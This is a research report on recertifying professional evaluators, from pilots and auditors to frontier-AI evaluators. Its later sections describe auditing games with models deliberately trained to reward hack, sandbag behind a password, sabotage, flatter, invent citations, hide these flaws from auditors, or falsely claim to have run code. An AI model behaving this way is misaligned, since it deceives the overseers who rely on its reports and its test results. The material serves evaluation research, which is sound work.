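Under the standard American rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months. Every six months, the captain must also pass a check or complete approved simulator training. Other airline pilots need a check or simulator training every year. A check combines oral or written questions about the aircraft with manoeuvres such as abandoning a take-off or continuing one after an engine fails. If a pilot does badly, the examiner may give some training on the spot and let the pilot try again. A pilot who still falls short can't fly for the airline until they pass. Many large airlines instead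 use their own training and evaluation programmes, which the regulator approves.

The nuclear industry uses knowledge exams, practical tests and reviews of past work to check reactor operators. An operator's licence lasts six years, but tests are more frequent. Operators must pass an operating test every year and complete a requalification programme of no more than 24 months, which includes a comprehensive written exam (FindLaw). In the operating test, they respond to simulated faults and show that they can carry out procedures around the plant. An operator who fails may have to complete extra training before returning to licensed duties. The regulator can renew a licence only if it also finds that the operator's past performance has been satisfactory (eCFR).

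| Job | How often | Practical test | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American smear readers | Every year | Ten slides in two hours | Retests; after a third failure, no slide reading until they retrain and pass |
| British mammogram readers | Twice a year | 60 cases, with feedback | Possible review or training for very low scorers |
| American airline captains | Every year, plus a check or simulator training within every six months | Manoeuvres and emergencies | No airline flying until they pass |
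| American reactor operators | Every year, plus a written exam in each programme of up to two years | Simulated faults and plant procedures | Possible retraining before they return to duty |

The tests do not cover every skill equally well. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step or recognising a failed instrument.

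Pilots may also learn to pass predictable checks without learning to handle the same emergencies when they come unexpectedly. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that regular training already covers. When the emergencies came as they do in training, the pilots responded well and much alike. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had practised responding to each emergency more than noticing that one had begun.

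AI evaluators could have the same problem. Someone who knows that an exercise is about sandbagging will look for signs of it, but in routine work they may accept a low score without question. A good practical test would not tell candidates which kind of fault to expect.

Both flying studies were small, and neither followed pilots between checks, so they can't show how quickly skills fade over that time. Going by Tatel's figures for physical skills in general, pilots' skill at manoeuvres they practise only in the simulator might fade noticeably within six months, but their skill at ordinary landings should not.

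Researchers can't easily compare tested pilots with untested ones, because airlines can't legally use a pilot who has skipped the required checks. Comparing accident rates before and after the rules would not help much either, since aircraft, automation and training improved over the same decades. Serious accidents are now so rare that even a large benefit could be hard to detect. Checks also come with training, so a pilot who flies better afterwards may have improved because of the practice rather than the need to pass. Studies of reactor operators face the same difficulties.

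Researchers could still learn something by varying how often pilots are checked. With its regulator's permission, an airline could check some pilots every six months and others every nine, then give both groups the same surprise emergency. American cervical screening offered a better opportunity to study the effect of testing, because one state tested the people who read its slides for years before the others did. But Crothers, Blond and Chmara found no solid evidence by 2014 that the test had improved patient care. Cervical cancer had become slightly less common since 2006, but it had been declining since 1975, and better screening technology may explain the change.

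### What a practical test needs

Examiners need to know the right answer to mark these tests. A biopsy shows whether a woman had cancer, and a simulator instructor knows which engine failed because the instructor shut it down. Tests are less reliable where no such proof exists. The cytology societies cite a programme in which three experts had called a set of slides unsatisfactory, but too few other readers agreed about over half of them. Examiners can throw out disputed cases, but the remaining cases may be easier than those in real work. PERFORMS can use harder cases because a biopsy proves the answer even when readers disagree.

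For a practical test to work, the task also has to stay much the same. Cancer cells look the way they did when Congress passed its law in 1988, so a good slide can be used for years, which gives examiners time to learn how hard it is. The College of American Pathologists generally wants at least 20 responses to a slide before using it in a test. An AI test case might need a similar trial, and in a field with few evaluators, many future candidates would see it during the trial.

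Finally, the test has to resemble the work. Mammogram readers are tested on their own screens and smear readers can use their own microscopes, but being alone and knowing they are being tested still affect what they do. The American nuclear regulator has separate rules for simulators and for the integrity of examinations (NRC), since a realistic test is of little use if candidates already know which faults it will include.

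A practical test for frontier AI evaluators could be fairly realistic. They already work on computers, so an examiner could give them a real model and their usual tools. The examiner might not have access to the newest models, and a two-hour test would not measure the judgement needed to plan weeks of work, but both problems seem solvable.

Examiners have only some of the right answers. They know which faults they planted, but there is no definitive test, equivalent to a biopsy, for the dangers of a new frontier model. Even if a dangerous behaviour later appears in use, it may depend on circumstances that the evaluator could not have tested.

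The biggest problem is keeping test cases current, because some of what evaluators need to know goes out of date within months. Examiners could reuse a case for several years if it tests statistics or the ability to judge whether a safety report's conclusion follows from its evidence. But they would need new cases almost every time to test how well evaluators search for new dangers, and they would have little chance to check beforehand whether a competent evaluator could solve them.

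## What keeps financial auditors and security testers competent?

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are sound. Security testers break into a company's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. These are the established jobs closest to AI auditing and red-teaming. American accountants pass a professional exam once and then only log training hours, but a regulator re-examines some of their finished audits. Many security testers take practical exams, and some of their certificates now expire after three years. Several studies suggest that these inspections improve audits, but nobody seems to have measured whether expiring certificates improve security tests.

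### One exam, then 40 hours a year

To become a certified public accountant in the United States, a candidate must pass a national exam and get a licence from a state. After that, most states require about 40 hours of continuing education a year, or 120 over three years, but don't require accountants to retake the exam. Accountants do much of this training online, in courses that end with a short test, and large firms run many of the courses for their own staff.

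Training hours may suit accountants better than AI evaluators, because accountants usually know well in advance what will change, while evaluators get no such notice when models start behaving in new ways under test. For example, American standard-setters published a new rule on revenue in 2014 that listed companies did not have to apply until 2018, so trainers had plenty of time to write courses.

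### How inspection works

American audit firms used to review each other. Even the largest had a peer review only once every three years, and the profession paid for the system. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

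PCAOB inspectors read parts of selected audits, such as the work on a client's revenue. They choose most because the audits look risky and a few at random, as Ho and Flook explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). If inspectors find a gap and the firm's response doesn't satisfy them, the PCAOB describes the gap in a public report that does not name the client. The firm must then do the missing work and change how it carries out later audits. The PCAOB also criticises weaknesses in a firm's quality control, but keeps those criticisms confidential if the firm fixes the weaknesses within 12 months.

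The most closely watched finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the firm signed an audit opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its latest report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, adds that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Even when the accounts are right, an auditor who skipped a check has done poor work, and an inspector can see this when the outcome doesn't reveal it. Inspectors could similarly catch an AI evaluator who carelessly tested a model that turned out to be harmless.

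### Do inspected firms do better audits?

Foreign companies listed in the United States must use auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some foreign governments have kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client might not survive the coming year. They also reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients manipulated reported profits less. Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began, and found the effect in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

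The comparison has two weaknesses. Governments chose whether to let inspectors in, so the countries that refused may have developed differently for other reasons. The measures of audit quality are also indirect. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* (Aobdia) checked several common measures against the PCAOB's inspection data. Some predicted deficiencies correctly, but audits with going-concern opinions had more deficiencies than others, perhaps because some auditors issue these opinions as a disclaimer. More going-concern opinions may therefore not mean better audits, in which case only two of Lamoreaux's three results point to an improvement.

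Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors trusted company accounts more once the PCAOB had started work. They measured how far a company's share price moved in the three days around its annual results, for a given gap between actual profits and analysts' forecasts:

share price movement = *c* × earnings surprise + other influences

Investors should react more strongly to figures they believe, so *c* should rise with trust. Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 companies with American auditors, whom the PCAOB began inspecting in 2003 and 2004, with 579 foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors it did not yet inspect. After inspections began, *c* rose by almost 20% relative to the foreign companies. With an increase of that size, a surprise that would have moved a share price by 1% moves it by nearly 1.2%.

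The timing is consistent with inspections causing the rise. The rise was not statistically significant when the researchers measured it from the end of the inspectors' first, limited visits in 2003, but it became clearer after the first full inspections. Former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, did not show the largest rise, as they should have if the scandals themselves had made companies more careful.

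A separate comparison covered small audit firms, which the PCAOB took three years to inspect. Companies whose auditors had already been inspected showed a similar rise relative to those whose auditors were still waiting. This comparison is the more convincing of the two because every company in it had an American auditor and most of the other new rules took effect at different times. But it is small, with 1,338 yearly observations.

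Investors could be wrong, though, so their trust doesn't prove that audits are good. Gipper and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of inspections from those of other parts of the new system, such as penalties and revised audit standards, and that they did not weigh the benefits against the costs. The strength of their results also depends somewhat on how they treat extreme earnings surprises. Gipper and Leuz held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study.

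*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to fail more clients' controls and charge higher fees. The failures were warranted, so the auditors had not simply become more cautious.

Inspections also improve audits that inspectors don't review. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, an account of research by Aobdia, a deficiency in one audit led auditors to work more hours on other audits under the same partner or at the same office. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign audit firms' clients in 55 countries. These clients were outside the PCAOB's concern because they were not listed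 in the United States. Their audits still improved after the audit firm's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone.

Good inspection results also seem to affect business decisions. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* reports that companies whose auditor received a report without deficiencies raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The response was larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors, perhaps because lenders there had little other information.

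*Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for oversight bodies around the world. Amsterdam Business School's summary, *Auditing the auditors*, reports that audit quality rose after countries set up such bodies, with some evidence that publishing inspection findings and enforcing the rules helped. The school's later news item, *How jurisdictions oversee auditors* (2026), describes the overall result more cautiously, as "some evidence" of an improvement.

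### Auditors also learn to expect inspection

A clean inspection can make auditors relax. Aobdia found that when inspectors reviewed an audit and reported no serious deficiency, the audit's quality fell the following year, and the team worked fewer hours on it two years later. Passing makes another review of that audit the next year less likely, so the team has less to fear. Some teams may also conclude that they had been doing more work than necessary.

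Audit firms inspect their own work too, and staff can often guess which audits the firm will choose. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that teams concentrated their effort on those audits, which made a good rating more likely. They also found some evidence that the client's accounts improved in the inspection year. But a rating earned this way overstates how well the team usually works. PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis wants inspectors to make more use of firms' internal assessments when deciding where to look, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That might help inspectors find risky clients, provided firms can't use the assessments to steer inspectors away from weak audits.

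Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Senior staff then went back over some of those audits and altered the files. Inspections depend on surprise as much as exams do, and inspectors of AI evaluators would have to keep secret which work they planned to review, in a field where most people know each other.

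### Why did deficiency rates fall so sharply?

In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found Part I.A deficiencies in 23% of them, down from 38% in 2024. Jha breaks down the rates by type of firm in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026):

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), US | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
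| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US global network firms | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The sharp one-year fall in American auditors' deficiency rates may not reflect competence alone. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of so large a fall at EY happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. It suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient, though it calls this explanation speculative. Under the Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can also privately ask the board to change a draft report before publication.

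There is other evidence for this. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the PCAOB concluded 33 auditing cases in 2025, only five of them after its previous chair left in July. Abroad, inspectors have reported problems in a growing share of listed-company audits since 2022, according to a survey of audit regulators described in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. But favouritism towards the biggest firms can't explain the whole fall, because rates at much smaller American firms dropped by at least as many points. The PCAOB is still looking for the causes.

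The Big Four's combined deficiency rate has also risen, from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It seems unlikely that their auditors became half as competent in two years. Inspectors' strictness and choice of audits probably explain some of both the rise and the fall. The rates are also a poor way to rank firms in a single year. Deloitte's 5% and KPMG's 13% come from 64 audits each, or about three deficient audits and eight, a difference that chance could produce. Lamoreaux's study and the one by Gipper and colleagues avoid the problem of inspectors' influence, because they measured outcomes that inspectors did not decide.

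### Cheating on training tests

Accountants' training tests have a worse record than inspections. In four sets of cases since 2019, American regulators have penalised large firms after staff shared answers:

| Firm | Regulator and year | What the regulator found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, United States | SEC, 2019 | Staff shared answers and lowered pass marks; senior staff also used stolen inspection plans | $50 million |
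| EY, United States | SEC, 2022 | Staff cheated on ethics exams and training tests; the firm misled investigators | $100 million |
| KPMG, Netherlands | PCAOB, 2024 | Hundreds of staff shared answers over five years; the firm gave investigators false information | $25 million |
| Deloitte, PwC and EY, Netherlands | PCAOB, 2025 | Staff shared answers widely, and the firms failed to prevent it | $3 million, $3 million and $2.5 million |

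At KPMG in the United States, partners in charge of audits shared test answers with each other and with junior staff, and also asked junior staff for answers. Some employees found they could change the pass mark by editing a number in the test's web link. A few passed with less than 25% of their answers right. Some of the tests were part of training that the SEC had ordered after earlier audit failures, so the cheating undid part of the remedy.

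Between 2012 and 2015, more than 200 of EY's American auditors used a software flaw to pass tests despite low scores. The firm disciplined some staff and warned the rest, but between 2017 and 2021, 49 of its staff sent or received answers to an ethics exam that accountants need for their licence. Hundreds more cheated on continuing education courses, and others knew but didn't report it. When the SEC asked about cheating, EY gave the impression that it had no current problem, although an employee had just reported one.

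These cases show that a pass in an unsupervised online test can prove little. Staff took the tests at their desks, colleagues had the same questions, and the employer that ran the tests needed everyone to pass so they could keep working. The same conditions would apply if AI companies or evaluation firms ran their own renewal tests. Staff cheated on ethics tests too, so ethics training offered no protection. The cases don't show how common cheating is, since regulators investigated only some firms, or that the people who cheated did worse audits.

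The risk of cheating has grown since most of this happened, because candidates can now get help from AI instead of a colleague. In December 2025 ACCA, a global accountancy body, announced that it would stop most remote exams from March 2026, citing the difficulty of preventing AI-assisted cheating. AI evaluators would be especially well placed to cheat this way, because they work with capable models all day. Supervising the tests would deal with much of the problem but also remove most of the convenience of small, frequent tests like the quarterly questions for American doctors.

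### Security certificates that expire

Security testers have a more demanding exam. The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), from the American training company OffSec, is among the certificates employers ask for most often. Candidates get nearly 24 hours to break into a small set of unfamiliar computers while a supervisor watches by webcam. They then have another 24 hours to write a report explaining each step.

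OffSec's OSCP certificate lasts for life. On 1 November 2024 OffSec added a second certificate, the OSCP+, which expires after three years. New candidates earn both by passing the same exam. Holders can renew the OSCP+ by taking a recertification exam, passing another of OffSec's qualifying exams or completing its continuing education programme. If they let it lapse, they still keep the OSCP. OffSec set the expiry date so that employers could take the plus sign as a sign that a tester's skills are current. Certification bodies also have a more bureaucratic reason to add an expiry date, since they are expected to have rules for recertification under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people.

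Changes to the exam give the argument some support. In 2022 OffSec added a section on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages user accounts in many corporate networks. Someone who passed in 2015 holds the same lifetime certificate without having taken that section. A client can't tell from the certificate whether that person has learned Active Directory at work, although almost anyone who tests corporate networks for a living will have had to.

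In online discussions, OSCP holders have complained that the exam covers fundamentals working testers use every week, so experienced people would be paying to repeat an entry-level test. Many see the expiry date mainly as a way to sell more exams. OffSec does profit from renewals, though this doesn't make its argument wrong. A better reason for doubt is that people can renew through training, without showing again that they can break into anything. Employers can also keep asking for an OSCP instead of an OSCP+, in which case the expiry date will change little.

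CREST, an industry body founded in Britain, certifies security testers. Its certificates generally last three years, and holders renew them by passing the current exam. CREST also accredits testing companies after reviewing their methods. But practical exams that reuse tasks can leak. In 2020, documents that seemed to include notes for CREST exams from the British security company NCC Group appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and CREST opened an investigation. Leaks hurt a practical exam more than a quiz because building a new network to attack takes much longer than writing a new question.

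The payment-card industry rechecks people most often. Its standards council, founded by the big card companies, qualifies assessors who check whether shops and payment processors protect card data. The assessors must take training and pass an exam every year. The council also reviews samples of their reports and can publicly list an assessor's company as needing to improve. It has not published figures that would show what the exams or the reviews achieve.

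The closest thing to a measurement of whether regular retesting works concerns the automated scanners that look for weaknesses in online shops. Companies that sell approved scans must pass a test in the payment card industry council's laboratory every year. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 faults they could switch on and off, and ordered scans from six products. None fully followed the council's guidelines, and shops could get a certificate with serious faults still in place. The study did not compare these vendors with untested ones, so the yearly test may still have improved the scans. But it evidently did not ensure thorough scans for ordinary customers, perhaps because vendors set up their products one way for the laboratory and another way for clients who want to pass.

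No published study appears to compare the work of security testers who had to renew a certificate with that of testers who did not, but OffSec accidentally made one possible when it changed its certificates in November 2024. As with American internists after 1990, people who qualified just before the change have only a lifetime certificate, while those who qualified just after also have one that expires, the OSCP+. Once the first OSCP+ certificates expire in November 2027, researchers could give both groups a network with planted faults and count how many they find. They would have to recruit testers for this, because reports to real clients are confidential and nobody knows what a tester missed.

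### Testing people or inspecting work?

Inspecting finished work has better evidence behind it in these professions, but mainly as a remedy for insufficient effort. Gipper and colleagues assume that auditors probably know how to improve their audits but don't because clients may not want to pay for the improvements. Inspection might also work on an AI evaluator who cuts corners before a product launch. But an evaluator who has never heard of a new way for models to hide their abilities needs to learn about it, and an inspector can help only if they know more than the evaluator does.

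A PCAOB-style body for AI would also have to start without the written standards that financial inspectors check audit files against, so its first findings might reflect inspectors' preferences as much as evaluators' mistakes.

How the inspection works seems to matter too. British doctors collect the evidence for their own revalidation, and revalidation had no detectable effect on patients. PCAOB inspectors choose which files to open, publish what they find and can penalise the firm. Carson and colleagues' results suggest that inspections work partly because of publication and enforcement.

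## Can an AI evaluator's skill be measured?

Periodic recertification is useful only if the renewal test distinguishes good evaluators from poor ones. Nobody seems to have built such a test for people who examine frontier models, but researchers have built most of the parts. They train a model to have a particular flaw, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and check what the auditors report. They call this exercise an auditing game and the flawed model a "model organism", after the animals biologists use in experiments.

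So far researchers have used these games mainly to compare methods and tools, and very few people have played them. The results show that a planted-fault test is feasible, but not yet whether someone who does well in a game also does well at work.

### What happens in an auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that aim. Reward hacking means getting high marks from whatever grades the model in training without doing what its makers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

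*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some ability tests. The other three were honest but could have harmless quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. To prove that a model was hiding an ability, the team had to show that it scored at least ten percentage points higher when the prompt contained a secret password.

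Three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. In a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. They also had to give evidence that a referee could follow.

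After the first phase, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two underperformers and flagged all three honest models. After the second phase, they had classified two correctly. Calling every model honest would have given three correct answers, so an exam would need to score missed flaws and false alarms separately.

The auditors were not beginners and had prepared most of their methods before the game began. Almost everyone would fail an exam this hard, so it would do little to show who was better. Taylor and colleagues say that one auditing team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often auditors succeed.

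An easier game had the opposite result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor called Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. One researcher then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. Coin tosses would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average.

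That researcher, Samuel Bowman, plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and is an author of the study. The game therefore shows that an expert can pass a test of this kind. An examiner would also need to know whether a weak evaluator would fail, which the game doesn't show.

### A collection of 56 flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues made enough test models for a much longer exam. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models in two different ways not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

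The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
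| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write a user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixed opening words for the model's answer, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The right tool made a big difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 with each of two of the helper-model tools.

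Other tools hindered the agent. Models that it had altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, so it wasted time on false leads. The agent also neglected useful tools, and in two-thirds of the runs where it could have given a model raw text to continue, it never did. Human evaluators also have to decide which tools to use and whether to believe the output, so a good exam should test this judgement.

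The agent's success also depended on how researchers planted the flaw. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A candidate tested on the easiest type might therefore score more than twice as high as an equally skilled candidate tested on the hardest.

Examiners would therefore have to measure the difficulty of each case before using it. AI agents could do this without showing the case to future candidates, an advantage in such a small field. The estimates would be rough because, according to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI auditors sometimes struggle where a human wouldn't, for example in keeping track of a long investigation.

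### How many cases does a fair test need?

A short test misclassifies many people through luck alone. Suppose that every case contains one fault, that all the faults are equally hard to find, and that a candidate finds each one with probability *p*. If the test has *n* cases and the pass mark is *m*, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to *n*

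where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. Take someone who finds 80% of faults and needs nine out of ten to pass. The chance of finding exactly nine is 10 × 0.8^9 × 0.2, or 27%. The chance of finding all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%. This person therefore passes 38% of the time.

| Test | Someone who finds 80% of faults passes | Someone who finds 95% of faults fails |
|---|---|---|
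| 10 cases, pass mark 9 | 38% | 9% |
| 50 cases, pass mark 45 | 5% | 4% |

Retakes make the short test worse. With three attempts on fresh cases, the person who finds 80% of faults has a 76% chance of passing at least once.

Fifty cases would be much fairer, but they may take too long. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors had 32 person-hours for each model. At that rate, fifty models would take one person 1,600 hours, or about 40 weeks of full-time work. Bowman had 24 minutes per model, so fifty would take 20 hours, but those saboteurs weren't hiding and an automated tool had already gathered the evidence. An exam with that many cases would have to rely on flaws that are fairly quick to find, though the ones that take longest may be the most dangerous.

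Examiners could partly avoid this problem by using smaller tasks. A candidate might need only a few minutes to find a bug in a scoring script or notice that a safety report claims more than its evidence supports. Fifty such tasks would fit into a day or two. They would test whether a candidate can check work, but not whether the candidate can plan an investigation.

The calculation also assumes that finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another, but someone who has never heard of sandbagging may miss every example of it. An exam should cover several kinds of flaw and report the results for each, since a good average could hide a kind that the evaluator always misses.

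### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Examiners know what behaviour they tried to plant in a model, but they can still be wrong about what the model does. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model, and then worked with seven. If an exam used a model that barely showed its planted behaviour, a careful candidate who found nothing wrong might lose a mark for a reasonable answer.

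Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" to questions about buying a car. When an auditor asked for its reasons, it gave none. A version retrained by another method could explain its answers, which made the same hidden rule easier to uncover.

Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models, and had an AI agent audit 163 of the models. The agent did best on race and worst on age. Damage to a model was related to how much evidence of bias the auditing tools could extract. The tools extracted more from race-biased models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less from gender-biased models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Because the direction varied, an examiner couldn't correct for damage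 by adding a few marks, and the study can't show that the damage caused these differences. Blending a flawed model with its undamaged original may help. In one example, a blend with 80% of the planted change showed the bias about as often as the flawed model did and was closer to the original in other respects.

It isn't clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small part of a model and may leave obvious traces, which would make their models easier to audit. Taylor and colleagues trained models to fool evaluators, and think flaws that arise by accident might be easier to find.

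Natural flaws would make better test cases when someone has confirmed them. Kane and colleagues used two such flaws, each in an open model. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, and Qwen3.6, a Chinese model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Other researchers had discovered the Qwen3.6 flaw through a large automated search for prompts, but a search can only confirm the flaws it finds. An examiner could use Qwen3.6 to test whether candidates notice the invented results, but couldn't safely mark someone down for reporting a different flaw, which might also be real.

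The same problem arises with planted flaws, because the model they are planted in may have faults of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to decide who has won. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an AI benchmark question whose official solution left out two samples without telling the person answering. Five AI models detected the omission, which the human experts had missed. The study scored the models by how well they matched the experts' corrections, so this finding didn't count as a match. An exam would need an appeals process so that candidates could get credit for real flaws the examiner had missed.

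Secrecy is another problem. The AuditBench models, their training data and the list of 14 behaviours are all public, which helps research but means that candidates could memorise the answers. Anthropic notes that people can't replay a game once they know the solution. Unlike a slide of cancer cells, a flawed model may be useless as a test as soon as one candidate talks about it. But examiners can make new models much more easily than they can find new cancers. Software wrote the training examples for AuditBench, so the slow part would probably be checking that each new model has the intended flaw.

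Finally, a candidate's score depends on the equipment they use. The auditors in the sandbagging game got one answer right before they could train the models and two afterwards, though they had also had more time by then. Anthropic's AI investigator solved the game by Marks and colleagues 13% of the time on its own, and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time, so a large computing budget can easily be mistaken for skill. Giving all candidates the same tools and budget would be fair, but their scores might then be a less reliable guide to how they perform with their own firm's equipment.

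### Do evaluators reach the same conclusion?

Much of an evaluator's work consists of judgments with no answer known in advance, such as whether a model's reply is dangerous or whether the evidence for a safety claim is strong enough. If specialists disagree about such questions, a test can't have a fair answer key for them.

Expert evaluators can disagree severely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the lowest acceptable value. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

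More training in the scoring guide might not have helped. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. On some questions, their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If an examiner had used one psychiatrist's ratings as the answer key, the other two could have failed for having a different professional philosophy.

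Evaluators agree more when the categories are concrete. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people familiar with mobile apps sorted 198 outputs from AI agents that operate phones. They labelled each one safe, unsafe or a failed action. Their agreement can be expressed as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

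Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 0.85, even though the sample included 40 borderline cases. An exam could concentrate on questions of this kind, but it would leave out some of the hardest judgements in the job.

AI judges could mark exams cheaply, but they may be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares four AI judges with clinicians on 50 responses. The stricter of two independent clinicians considered 52% of the responses appropriate. The AI judges' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. An examiner who relied on them might pass candidates a specialist would fail.

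A marker can also be consistent without being right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of a benchmark's own scoring system on the same 2,160 attempts at customer-service tasks. The verdicts matched on only 56.2% of attempts, when two coin flips would match half the time. Yet when the AI judge assessed an attempt twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. A candidate appealing an AI judge's mark would therefore gain little from having the same judge mark the exam again.

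None of these studies had two professional teams evaluate the same frontier model from start to finish, so they can't show how often such teams would reach the same conclusion. Developers could find out by hiring two evaluators to test for the same danger and comparing their reports, as the AI Evaluator Forum in effect asks them to do in its letter. The answer would be worth having before anyone sets a pass mark.

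### Auditing a company's governance

A flawed model can test only part of an auditor's job. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a developer's information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor could be excellent at finding hidden behaviours and still not notice that managers ignored the results.

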